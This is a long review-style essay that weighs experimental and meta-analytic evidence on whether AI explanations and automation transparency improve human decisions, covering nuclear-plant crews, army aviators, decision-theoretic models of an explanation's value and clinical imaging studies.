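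On either view, designers should not count on a noticeable improvement in accuracy. The wider interval includes both large gains and large losses. Under the narrower one, designers could reasonably hope for a gain of about three percentage points at most.

Two other experiments also found no benefit. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw an AI prediction and then an explanation. Their accuracy went from 64.8% before the explanation to 62.0% after it when the prediction was correct, and stayed at 33.7% when the prediction was wrong. There was no sign that explanations were more persuasive when the system was right, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30% of the people who saw only predictions were more accurate than the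 AI. The share was similar among people who saw neutral explanations and lower among those who saw explanations designed to be persuasive.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Even if explanations improved people's decisions, it might be better to let the AI decide alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (g = −0.23, with an interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

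Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI alone was 73% accurate, and people using the AI were 69% accurate. The AI helped them, but they would have done better to copy it every time. When classifying photographs of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and people using the AI 90%. Both results fit the general pattern, in which people using AI tended to outperform both people alone and the AI alone when people started out better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when it was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

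Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference, either to the gain over people alone or to the gap with the better partner. They suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work. Their evidence on explanations is weaker than Haag's because they compared conditions with and without explanations across very different experiments, while Haag compared groups within the same experiment who did the same task with the same model. If researchers tended to add explanations when a task was hard, for example, Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison could hide a real benefit. Haag's result is therefore the main reason to expect little from explanations.

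In October 2026 the same team published *AutoAnalysis*, a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and keep up to date by finding papers, deciding which ones qualify and extracting the numbers. It covers only generative AI, such as chatbots, and shares almost no studies with the earlier work, but the pattern is the same. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). They did worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the effect sizes allowed that comparison.

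This time, the gain over unaided people was larger when the AI provided an explanation (p = 0.002). This need not contradict Haag's finding, because the comparison is different. In the meal experiment, the equivalent gain would be the difference between 74% and the unaided 46.5%, and the test here was whether such gains are bigger in studies with explanations. The systems that gave explanations may also have given better answers. This is a serious possibility because Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it was better than they were. They also tested many features of the studies one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe the results as exploratory. To show that explanations caused the larger gains, researchers would have to give two groups the same answers from the same model and explain the answers to only one group.

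Designers who want more accurate decisions have options besides explanations. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed existing experiments to estimate how accurate decisions would be if people and AI judged each case independently and a fixed procedure combined their answers. This was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of 16 conditions. On data from the first skin-lesion study, in which explanations had not clearly improved clinicians' accuracy, it raised accuracy by three percentage points. It did worse in some conditions with fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were barely better than chance and so had little to contribute.

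### Explanations combined with feedback

In most of these experiments, participants never learn whether their answers were right, and this could greatly affect whether explanations help. Suppose a program rates reviews and highlights the words behind each rating, but often misreads sarcasm. A user who learns the correct answer after each review may notice that the program goes wrong when it highlights "great" in a sarcastic sentence, and start to ignore it in those cases. Without feedback, the same highlighting may make the wrong rating look well supported.

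*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 decisions, with no practice or feedback. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers.

When people had explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of human or AI alone (g = −0.31, with a 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, from −0.48 to −0.11). When they had both, the estimate was positive (0.30, from −0.18 to 0.48). The estimated difference between the two was large (0.60), but its interval runs from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, there was no good evidence that feedback made a difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations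 help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

This idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only 24 effect sizes were for explanations with feedback, compared with 148 for explanations without it, and according to Berger and colleagues' list of studies, those 24 come from just four papers. None of the 74 papers reported an experiment that gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others. The researchers checked whether other features of the studies could account for the result, and its direction stayed the same, but they could check only recorded features.

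Two of the four papers also give reason for doubt, because they compared explanations with simpler AI support. Bansal and colleagues gave participants feedback on questions from a law school admission test and on reviews of beer and books. Schemmer and colleagues report that people with explanations did better in that study than either people or AI alone, but no better than people who saw only the AI's certainty. Alufaisan and colleagues also gave feedback, in a task where participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Participants were right 63.9% of the time with AI support but no explanations, and 60.0% of the time with explanations. Feedback was not enough to make the explanations useful in these experiments. The positive estimate may partly reflect tasks on which people and AI work well together with or without an explanation.

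A direct test would need four groups using the same model: one with explanations, one with feedback, one with both and one with neither. Researchers would also need to measure how accuracy changes over time, because an average over 30 decisions includes the early ones, made before anyone has had a chance to learn. Haag's meta-analysis cannot provide this evidence because it excluded experiments that showed explanations only after a task to help people with the next one.

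Even if the combination works, some designers will not be able to use it because outcomes are known too late or not at all. A program that forecasts daily sales can show users how yesterday's forecast turned out, but a radiologist may wait weeks for a biopsy result, and a lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid their loans.

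## Does transparency help people who supervise automated systems?

In the experiments that Haag pooled, people made each decision themselves after seeing a program's advice. Pilots, nuclear plant operators and soldiers in charge of drones often supervise automation instead. They watch it act, direct it and take over when something goes wrong. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) calls the difficulty with this arrangement an "automation conundrum". The more reliable the automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice trouble and intervene effectively. Showing supervisors what the automation is doing might keep them ready to intervene without giving up the benefits of automation.

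### Seeing into automation and seeing through it

When human-factors researchers call automation transparent, they mostly mean that operators can see *into* it. In remote control and computer networking, the word means that people can see *through* the automation to the task. For example, someone steering a distant robot arm over a fast, well-made link can feel as if they were handling the objects directly. Designers following the first meaning add information about the automation, while those following the second hide it. Skraaning and colleagues recommend the word "apparency" for the first meaning, though they mostly use "transparency" themselves.

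They use the Boeing 737 MAX to show how much can depend on the choice. Boeing gave this aircraft larger engines, mounted further forward and higher, which made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply. To make it handle like earlier 737s, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down without alerting the pilots when a sensor indicated a steep climb. The company treated MCAS as a fail-safe background function and left it out of the flight manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, and the pilots struggled to counter a system they could not see or understand.

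Telling pilots about MCAS might have saved those flights, but there is no comparison group to test this, and the design had other weaknesses, such as relying on a single sensor. Hidden automation can work very well. Electronic stability control in cars corrects skids without telling the driver how, and it saves thousands of lives a year. Hiding automation seems reasonable when people almost never need to step in, but designers can misjudge how often they will need to, as Boeing did.

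### The SAT model

The best-known guide to displays that let people see into an automated system is the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. An agent here is software that pursues a goal with some independence. The model builds on Endsley's theory, which divides situation awareness into perceiving a situation, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. Each of the model's three levels supplies information about the agent for one of these steps.

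*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes an experiment by Stowers and colleagues that illustrates how the levels can be shown in a display. Participants directed unmanned vehicles, and an agent offered them two plans, A and B, for each mission. In one mission, Plan A used an aircraft called Hawk and a ground vehicle called Panther to search for a man.

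| SAT level | What it discloses | Information about Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals and proposed action | The basic plan |
| 2 | The agent's reasoning | Hawk is the fastest aircraft, and both vehicles are good at searching where visibility is poor. A panel shows how much weight the agent gives to time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage |
| 3 | Projected outcomes | Hawk should arrive first, and Panther should move quickly along the base road |
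| 3, with uncertainty | The limits of the projection | The agent does not know how long the search will take, and assumes that it will be short |

Chen and colleagues do not require every display to include all three levels. An operator with seconds to decide might need to see only the proposed action and its likely result.

In a similar experiment by Mercado and colleagues, participants accepted 87% of the agent's correct recommendations when the display included its reasons, an increase of 11%. Adding information about uncertainty raised the rate to 89%, but this further increase was not statistically significant. The results are decent evidence for showing reasons in that task, but weak evidence about Level 3 in general, because other researchers put different things in the upper part of the display.

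| Experiment | Added after the agent's reasons | Effect of the additions |
|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | Uncertainty | Trust increased only with uncertainty information |
| Stowers and colleagues | Predicted outcomes, then uncertainty | Uncertainty information lowered ratings of usability |
| Selkowitz and colleagues | Predicted outcomes, then uncertainty | Situation awareness improved with predicted outcomes, but not once the display also included uncertainty |

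All three teams based their displays on the SAT model. Wright and colleagues, who did not use the model's levels to define their conditions, added the time when the agent received its information. An operator would read that there was dense fog on the route and that the report was an hour old. The timestamp seemed to create ambiguity, since the fog might have cleared in that hour.

Skraaning and colleagues found such inconsistencies even between displays from the laboratory that created the model, and some displays presented information from one level as part of another. The levels in these experiments are also cumulative, so people who see a prediction have more to read than people who see only the reasons. If they do worse, the prediction may be unhelpful or the screen may be too full. Skraaning and colleagues conclude that it would be premature to treat the model as validated.

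Some variation is unavoidable, because a display for a search aircraft must show different facts from one for a robot that follows a squad of soldiers. But "provide Level 3 transparency" cannot serve as a design recommendation until designers can agree on whether a given display provides it. At present, a negative result could always mean that the team built the wrong version of Level 3 transparency.

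### Why the reviews disagree

Four syntheses cover this field. Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft reviewed five experiments in 2020. Van de Merwe and colleagues screened 1,575 papers and kept 17 on safety-critical work, mostly military. Sargent, Walters and Wickens pooled effect sizes from a much larger set of studies in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (2023). Rajabiyazdi's *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (2023) is another meta-analysis, with stricter rules about which displays to compare.

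| Synthesis | Studies | Method | Finding on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft | 5 | Narrative review | People used automation more accurately, but more transparency did not consistently bring more improvement |
| Van de Merwe and colleagues | 17 | Narrative review by type of task | Generally favourable |
| Sargent and colleagues | 81 | Meta-analysis | Large reduction in errors |
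| Rajabiyazdi | 46 eligible, 10 in the comparison | Meta-analysis | No average improvement established |

The favourable trend that van de Merwe and colleagues report depends on what participants were doing. In six studies, participants judged an agent's proposals, and transparency tended to make their judgements more accurate without adding to their workload. In five, they supervised automation and could intervene, and the results were again mostly good. In the remaining six, they only watched, and only one of these studies measured their performance. Only two of the 17 studies found that transparency increased workload.

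Many of the studies reported too few statistics to pool, so van de Merwe and colleagues compared the directions of the results. This method cannot show how large a benefit is, and it gives an experiment with 10 participants as much weight as one with 176. Twelve of the studies tested people with no expertise in the job, mostly students and local residents. Four tested experts, but in two of those studies the experts were car drivers.

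Short (2026) reports in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* that Sargent and colleagues found transparency reduced errors with an effect size of 0.99, roughly ten times Haag's estimate for explanations. The reduction was 1.02 in routine work and 0.44 when the automation failed. The second figure matters more for supervisors, whose main job is to deal with failures. People also depended more on the automation when transparency increased, and this effect was larger during failures (0.92) than in routine work (0.22). It is odd that people depended more on failing automation yet made fewer errors, so the figures for errors and dependence may come from different experiments.

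The average also covers very different features. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Sargent and colleagues counted raw data behind the automation's advice, ratings of its confidence, and instructions about its algorithms as transparency. Raw data might improve performance by helping people do the task themselves, rather than by helping them understand the automation. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) tested this by varying how much additional information people saw when choosing a vehicle, and whether they also saw a recommendation. The extra information significantly improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it, so in that task, at least, it did not simply help people work out the answer themselves.

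Rajabiyazdi tried to group similar experiments together. One of her comparisons covered experiments in which one group saw one more type of information about the automation, such as its status, than the other group did. Of the 30 eligible experiments that measured task performance, ten fitted this comparison and reported usable data. Her summary of the work, *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, concludes that these ten do not establish that performance improves on average in comparable studies.

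That is a weaker claim than saying that transparency has no effect. Ten experiments can easily fail to detect a modest benefit, and when Rajabiyazdi grouped them by the number of tasks participants had to do, two of the three groups contained only two experiments each. She had not yet assessed the quality of the studies or checked for publication bias, the tendency for favourable results to be published more often. If unfavourable results are missing, the true average effect would be even lower.

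The two meta-analyses may disagree partly because a display that adds reasons, predictions and warnings together could help more than one that adds a single item. Rajabiyazdi analyzed such combinations separately. Her analysis is closer to what a designer needs when deciding whether to add a particular panel, but she has too little data to give an answer. Sargent and colleagues have more data, but they pooled the features, so a designer cannot tell which ones produced the benefit.

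### Three experiments with nuclear operators

Very few experiments have tested trained professionals on realistic equipment. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) report three such experiments in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. Licensed crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of a whole nuclear plant.

The first two experiments studied automation that controls individual components, such as an interlock that prevents a pump from starting under unsafe conditions. In a conventional control room, operators can find it hard to distinguish the effects of this automation from the behaviour of the plant. The transparent displays showed automatic activity beside the relevant component, and operators could open dedicated displays to inspect controllers and programs in detail. They also received spoken and visual messages about what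 the automation was doing.

In the third experiment, an agent ran procedures across the whole plant, including a start-up from cold. The crews monitored it and intervened if it was interrupted. Without transparency, they had to infer the state of the plant from readings such as temperatures and pressures. With transparency, they also had two separate displays that showed the current step, alerts, and the agent's past and upcoming actions.

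| | Experiments 1 and 2: components | Experiment 3: procedure agent |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | No change in the first; improved in the second | No change |
| Perceived workload | Lower | No change |
| Reaching goals, such as completing a start-up | Improved | No change |
| Noticing abnormal plant conditions | Improved | Worse |
| Response to faults | Faster | No clear benefit |

The crews in the third experiment also checked system information less often when they had the agent's displays. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency seems to work for component-level automation, but that developers should be cautious about extending it to agents. That caution is justified, but only one of the three experiments involved an agent, and it also differed from the other two in several other ways.

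Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to monitor the plant and the agent at the same time, and that the separate displays attracted their attention. This fits the results well, since the crews got worse at noticing abnormal conditions in the plant. Their workload ratings did not rise, which suggests that they looked in the wrong place without feeling overburdened. But separate displays cannot be the whole explanation, because the first two experiments also had some. The crews in those experiments could also see automatic activity on the screens they were already using to run the plant, which may explain the difference.

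The agent's displays may also have given the wrong kind of information. They listed what the agent had done and would do, but apparently not why. In the second experiment, situation awareness improved when spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. Crews in the first experiment got no such reasons, but they still performed better with transparency. Missing reasons might therefore explain the lack of improvement in situation awareness, but probably not the missed plant conditions.

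Changes in measurement could explain even less, because a different questionnaire would not make crews miss an abnormal reading. The first two experiments used a questionnaire in which operators rated their own awareness, while the third tested their awareness of the plant's condition. These methods can give different results. In another study that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, transparency improved situation awareness when researchers questioned people about the situation, but not when people rated themselves.

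Finally, operators who run a plant themselves can use information about an interlock to decide what to do next. When an agent carries out the procedure, similar information may not change what the operators do. This could explain why the displays did not help, but not why they did harm, because the crews without the displays were supervising the same agent.

Distraction is the most convincing of these explanations. To test it, researchers could show the same agent's activity either on separate screens or within the main plant displays, and do the same for component-level automation. If distraction causes the harm, moving the information into the main displays should remove it for both kinds of automation, whereas if agents cause the harm, it should remain wherever the information appears.

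### More accurate decisions without more errors caught

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a much larger experiment on a simpler task. For each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles by weighing their travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, while allowing for conditions such as rain. A program called the Recommender suggested a vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

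In half of the missions, the display showed little more than the weight the Recommender gave each factor. In the other half, it also showed how the Recommender had calculated each vehicle's scores and which conditions it had included. If the Recommender had left out rain on one vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph. A careful participant could spot the mistake and choose the other vehicle.

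With the fuller display, participants accepted correct advice more often, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the program more. They followed incorrect advice about as often as before, so their decisions improved overall. That improvement is a real benefit for someone who chooses vehicles all day. A safety engineer might still be disappointed, because people caught no more errors even though the display contained the evidence of each one.

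According to the study, people in other experiments with similar tasks also accepted correct advice more often when the system was more transparent, but got little or no better at rejecting wrong advice. In one of these experiments (Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

About half of the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told them that these labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right. This information did not improve decisions overall. Students who saw it rejected more wrong advice when confidence was lower, but they also rejected more correct advice.

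This is partly because even "somewhat confident" advice was more likely to be right than wrong, so a participant with no other information would do best to accept it every time. The label could help only by prompting people to check the display more effectively, and there was no sign that it did. The researchers contrast this with an earlier study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots received advice about ice on their aircraft. Low-confidence advice there was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could improve their accuracy just by rejecting it. A confidence figure is therefore most useful when it sometimes changes what a person should do by default.

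*Calibrating reliance on automated advice* also found that higher transparency helped people manage unmanned vehicles, in an experiment where researchers warned participants whose trust was inappropriate to slow down and check the display. The warnings did not make decisions more accurate. The benefit of transparency in this kind of task therefore looks fairly solid, but participants in the 2024 experiment had only one task and up to 25 seconds for each decision. Few operators in the field work under such conditions.

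### When the display competes with other work

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) tested transparency on people with much more to do. Twenty-four US Army aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, worked on a simplified cockpit simulation. They responded to warning lights, retuned radios when they heard their callsign, kept a moving circle on a target, and managed fuel levels, all at once. When a model of the tasks' demands predicted that an aviator would be overloaded, the automation could take over the task whose removal would help most.

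Each aviator tried four versions of the system. The display either showed the automation's state and reasons or left them out, and the automation either suggested taking over a task or took it over without approval. The researchers predicted that the transparent display would reduce workload and improve situation awareness and trust.

The extra information on the display increased the aviators' workload (p = 0.002), and they became less efficient at handling several tasks. They also had a poorer understanding of the situation and of what would happen next (p = 0.005). Trust did not clearly change (p = 0.098), though it was higher when the aviators could decide whether to hand over a task. The best overall combination was automation that asked before taking over a task and a display without the extra information.

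The result seriously weakens any claim that transparency helps supervisors without adding to their workload. The participants were experienced aviators, and the researchers measured workload through ratings, performance and physical signs such as pupil size. But the study had only 24 participants and tested one transparent display in a low-fidelity simulation. A smaller or better-placed panel might have taken less of the aviators' attention.

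Vogl and colleagues recommend leaving the extra information out by default and providing it on request or only in certain phases of a flight. Their results support leaving it out by default, at least for similar displays and workloads. They did not test providing it on request or by flight phase, and an aviator who is already struggling with four tasks may not have time to ask for an explanation.

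## Why does the same explanation help in one task or domain and not in another?

Extra information about automation helped students who chose one vehicle at a time and hindered aviators who were doing four tasks at once. Working out how much an explanation could contribute to a particular decision can help explain such differences. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) do this with decision theory, treating an explanation as a signal whose value is the improvement it allows in a stated decision.

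### What an explanation could be worth

Researchers who use this method first have to define the decision. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, a doctor decides whether to order an invasive biopsy. Ordering the biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, while not ordering it always scores 0.5. The doctor has a chest X-ray, an AI model's prediction and an explanation of the prediction.

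Guo and colleagues then define three quantities. In the table, R(x) is the average score of an ideal decision-maker who sees x and draws every correct inference from it.

| Quantity | Definition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | R(case information) − R(nothing) | The best attainable improvement over knowing only how common the disease is |
| Human-complementary value | R(case information) − R(people's own decisions) | The part of that improvement that people are not already achieving |
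| Behavioural value | Users' average score with the explanation − their average score without it | The effect on actual users |

The theoretic value does not depend on the explanation, because software computes the explanation from the AI's inputs and prediction. The explanation therefore adds no information about the case beyond what they contain. For example, a highlighted page has the same words as a plain one. An ideal reader would gain nothing from the highlighting, so a designer who adds it is assuming that real readers miss things.

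This argument assumes that the user has access to all the information the AI has. But a plant operator may have no other way to learn that an interlock has blocked a pump, in which case a display that shows this provides new information.

For the biopsy decision, Guo and colleagues used hospital records to estimate a theoretic value of about 0.12, on top of the roughly 0.5 that an ideal doctor would score without looking at the patient. They simulated the doctors' decisions by applying rules to radiology reports. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which would mean, if real doctors had made these decisions, that they were getting almost nothing out of the X-rays. Because the decisions were simulated, the example shows how to do the calculation but provides little evidence about medicine.

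Their reanalysis of two earlier experiments is more informative because real people took part. In Lai and Tan's experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, participants judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | Heat map of influential words | +10 points (7 to 13) |
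| Fake hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 points (4 to 11) |
| Fake hotel reviews | Heat map of randomly chosen words | +7 points (3 to 10) |
| Positive or negative book reviews | Four kinds | Between 0 and +1 point |
| Positive or negative beer reviews | Four kinds | Between −2 and 0 points |

Most people are poor at spotting fake reviews. Without explanations, participants achieved only about a fifth of the improvement that an ideal reader could. The similar reviews and the genuine heat map each contained between a quarter and two-fifths of what participants were missing. By contrast, people can easily tell from a beer review whether the reviewer liked the beer, and the explanations added almost no information to what participants had already worked out. Guo and colleagues say that their method would have predicted the disappointing result. The claim is fair, but they did the calculation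 after seeing the results, and for only two tasks.

The effect of the random heat map is harder to explain this way. Its highlights had nothing to do with whether a review was fake, yet it produced most of the benefit of the real heat map. Perhaps people follow an AI more readily when its advice appears to come with reasons, which could be good or bad depending on how often the AI is right.

### When it pays to override the AI

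Suppose an AI advises on 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and is right on 80. A user who always follows the advice gets 80 right. A more critical user who rejects ten of the 20 wrong answers, but also five of the correct ones, gets 85 right. If that user had rejected only two wrong answers and the same five correct ones, the score would have been 77, which is worse than always following the advice.

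In general, let *e* be the AI's error rate, *d* the share of its errors that users catch, and *w* the share of its correct advice that they wrongly reject. Compared with always following the AI, accuracy changes by

> e·d − (1 − e)·w

The first user has e = 0.2, d = 0.5 and w = 0.0625, so the change is 0.10 − 0.05, a gain of five points. If d were 0.1, the change would be 0.02 − 0.05, a loss of three points. The user gains only if d/w is greater than (1 − e)/e.

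| AI's accuracy | d/w must exceed | Correct advice that users can afford to reject if they catch half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 80% | 4 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

The more accurate an AI is, the better its users must therefore be at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. The neurosurgeons' model was wrong on 12% of scans, so they had to be more than seven times as likely to reject a wrong grade as a right one, and they barely managed it.

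An explanation affects accuracy by changing *d* and *w*. Compared with AI-only support, accuracy changes by *e* times the change in *d*, minus (1 − *e*) times the change in *w*. Suppose that people who see no explanation reject 30% of the advice, whether it is right or wrong, and that an explanation lowers both figures to 20%. The explanation has not made them better at telling right advice from wrong. Yet if the AI is right 80% of the time, their accuracy rises from 62% to 68%, because most of the advice they were rejecting was correct. If the AI is right half the time, their accuracy stays at 50%, and if it is right only 40% of the time, their accuracy falls from 46% to 44%.

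So the same explanation can affect behaviour in the same way in three settings but help in only one. This may be how the random heat map worked. For the same reason, a persuasive explanation could do well in a trial and then cause harm when the AI's accuracy drops on unfamiliar cases.

The formula is a simplification. When a task has more than two possible answers, someone who rejects wrong advice may choose another wrong answer, so catching errors gains less than e·d. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally bad.

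### Fit between explanation and task

The formula specifies what an explanation has to achieve, but not which kind of explanation would achieve it. Cognitive fit theory offers some guidance. Iris Vessey proposed it in 1991 to explain why people made better decisions with graphs in some experiments and with tables in others. She argued that each format suits certain tasks. TheorizeIt's reference page *Cognitive fit theory* quotes her claim that when the format matches the task, "there will be no need to transform the mental representation" to solve the problem. When the match is poor, people have to translate the information into a usable form. According to *Adaptive cognitive fit* (2022), that takes mental effort and lowers performance.

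Vessey and Galletta tested the idea in *Cognitive Fit*, also in 1991. *Decision making with visualizations* reproduces their materials, which showed a year of bank deposits and withdrawals as either a graph or a table. Participants used one of these for a spatial or a textual task. A graph shows at once when withdrawals overtook deposits, for instance, while a table is better for finding the exact deposit for May. Participants generally preferred tables, but the researchers advised designers to study the task rather than follow people's preferences.

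By the same logic, a heat map over a scan is much more useful for locating a lesion than for judging how dangerous it is. To judge the danger, the doctor has to work out which features in the highlighted region affected the model's output.

Ud Din and colleagues compare three small studies of prostate MRI whose results are consistent with this. In two of them, with ten clinicians each, radiologists found feature attributions hard to interpret and did not get better at detecting lesions. In the third, seven clinicians used an interactive explanation based on clinical concepts and became more accurate at scoring lesions on the standard scale for how suspicious they look. All three studies involved the same organ, type of scan and profession, so the domain cannot explain the difference.

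Fit between explanation and task may not account for the difference either. The radiologists' main complaint about the attributions was that they marked the wrong places, and an inaccurate map would be unhelpful for any task. Fit is also not sufficient, since the first skin-lesion system gave explanations in dermatologists' own terms without clearly improving their accuracy. And if researchers decide that an explanation fitted the task only after they see that it helped, the theory can't be proved wrong. To test it properly, they would need to follow Vessey and Galletta's design by crossing two tasks with two explanations, and predict beforehand which pairs will work.

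The theory has limits even for graphs and tables. Bacic and Henry (2018), in *Task-Representation Fit's Impact on Cognitive Effort*, measured the mental effort of 68 people directly. The fit between task and representation affected effort only on the more complex tasks, and effort affected how long people took but not how accurate they were. If explanations work the same way, an explanation that fits the task better might save users time without making them more accurate.

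Shaft and Vessey found that people whose comprehension of software improved tended to modify it better when there was cognitive fit, but worse when there was not. Something similar may have happened to the nuclear crews who received displays about a procedure agent and then missed more abnormal conditions in the plant. These results suggest that a better understanding of a system can interfere with people's work, although designers often assume it will improve that work.

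### Checking, stakes and time

Guo and colleagues argue that explanations can improve decisions even when people can't use them to verify the AI's advice. They attribute the opposite view, which is influential, to Fok and Weld. They point out that a statement of the AI's overall accuracy doesn't verify any single answer, but can still prompt people to rely on their own knowledge when the AI is unreliable. Accuracy also rose with the random heat map, which people couldn't use to verify the AI's answers either.

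Separating two ways of improving resolves part of the disagreement. People who perform worse than the AI can get closer to its level by following it more often, without verifying anything. To outperform the AI, they have to reject its wrong advice much more often than its correct advice, and they probably can't do that without a way to check the advice or good independent knowledge.

Explanations that allow checking should be most useful when an answer is slow to find but quick to check. If an AI answers a question about a 60-page contract and points to the relevant clause, a lawyer can read in a minute what could have taken an hour to find. The beer review task was quick to solve, so there was little point in checking an explanation. The hotel review task was difficult, but a list of highlighted words does not prove that a review is fake. Both tasks are popular with researchers, partly because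 anyone can attempt them, but neither is a good test of explanations that allow checking. The experiment with students choosing vehicles also showed that people can miss errors even when an explanation exposes all of them.

Whether an explanation is worth using depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose the AI's errors are mostly missed tumours, while users' wrong rejections mostly lead to an unnecessary second scan, and a missed tumour is ten times as bad. The user who caught only two errors and rejected five pieces of correct advice has lowered accuracy by three points, but has prevented 20 units of harm and caused five. The required ratio of *d* to *w* is a tenth of what it was. A hospital could therefore reasonably adopt an explanation that a film-recommendation company would drop, even if users responded to it the same way in both settings.

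Time pressure affects whether people use the explanation. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with doctors and pharmacists prescribing cancer drugs, who said they sometimes skipped explanations because reading them delayed the decision or because they seemed redundant. An unread explanation cannot help anyone catch errors, though its presence may still reassure people.

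The format of an explanation may matter more when people are hurried. In research on interruptions, Speier cites evidence that people under stress rely on the visual cues that are easiest to pick up, and suggests that graphs may then help with some tasks even when a table would normally be better. Bacic and Henry's finding also suggests that extra effort that only slows people down in a relaxed experiment could cause mistakes under a deadline. Neither study involved AI. To find out whether hurried users need different explanations, researchers would have to vary both the time limit and the explanation in the same experiment.

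### Evidence from medicine

In the imaging review by Ud Din and colleagues, about 70% of the assessments of trust and of decision-making were positive, so medicine may appear to be a domain where explanations work. Of the 11 assessments of decision-making that were not positive, six were mixed, four found no effect and one was negative.

These counts probably overstate the benefit, partly because they include the glioma study as a success. The reviewers also rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, and the median study had ten clinicians. Twenty-one of the 51 studies only collected opinions or had a few experts inspect the explanations, without measuring whether diagnoses changed.

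The better studies are less encouraging. Twenty-eight clinicians who assessed breast cancer images were less accurate when the system added maps of the tumour's location than when it gave the simplest form of AI support. In an emergency department, 45 doctors saw an accurate model's predictions and heat maps for chest X-rays during routine work on COVID-19, and did not change their diagnoses. But another study under clinical conditions, at three centres, reported a significant improvement. The last two studies both examined medical imaging in practice, so "medicine" is too broad a category to predict whether an explanation will help.

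In some of the mixed studies, explanations made clinicians more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The overall result then depends on how many wrong predictions the researchers include. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by five percentage points on cases where the model is right and lowers it by 15 where the model is wrong. Average accuracy rises by three points if the model is wrong on 10% of the test cases, but falls by three points if it is wrong on 40%. Researchers often add extra errors to study overreliance, so they may report harm from an explanation that would help in ordinary use.

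The evidence on trust is also inconsistent. Rosenbacke and colleagues searched for studies up to March 2023 and found ten that measured how explanations affected the trust of practising clinicians. Trust increased in five, did not change in three, and either increased or decreased in two, depending on the explanation. All ten had at least a moderate risk of bias.

| Type of data | Increased trust | No effect | Either way |
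|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Tables of patient data | 1 | 0 | 2 |

These studies are too limited to support a firm conclusion about the difference between images and tables. One of the three studies that found no effect had only two doctors. Both studies with varying results came from the same research team, which compared several kinds of explanation and so had more opportunity to find variation. Some of the positive results are opinions about explanations, not differences between people who saw explanations and people who did not. In a study of pathology software, for example, about 70% of respondents agreed that the explanations had increased their trust.

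Even within a single ward, clinicians want explanations more for some tasks than for others. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia. The interviewees valued explanations most when the case was complex or unfamiliar. One nurse saw less need for an explanation when a tool recommends a bed for a patient than when it diagnoses pneumonia that could be confused with another lung disease. Interviewees also expected explanations to matter less as they got used to a tool.

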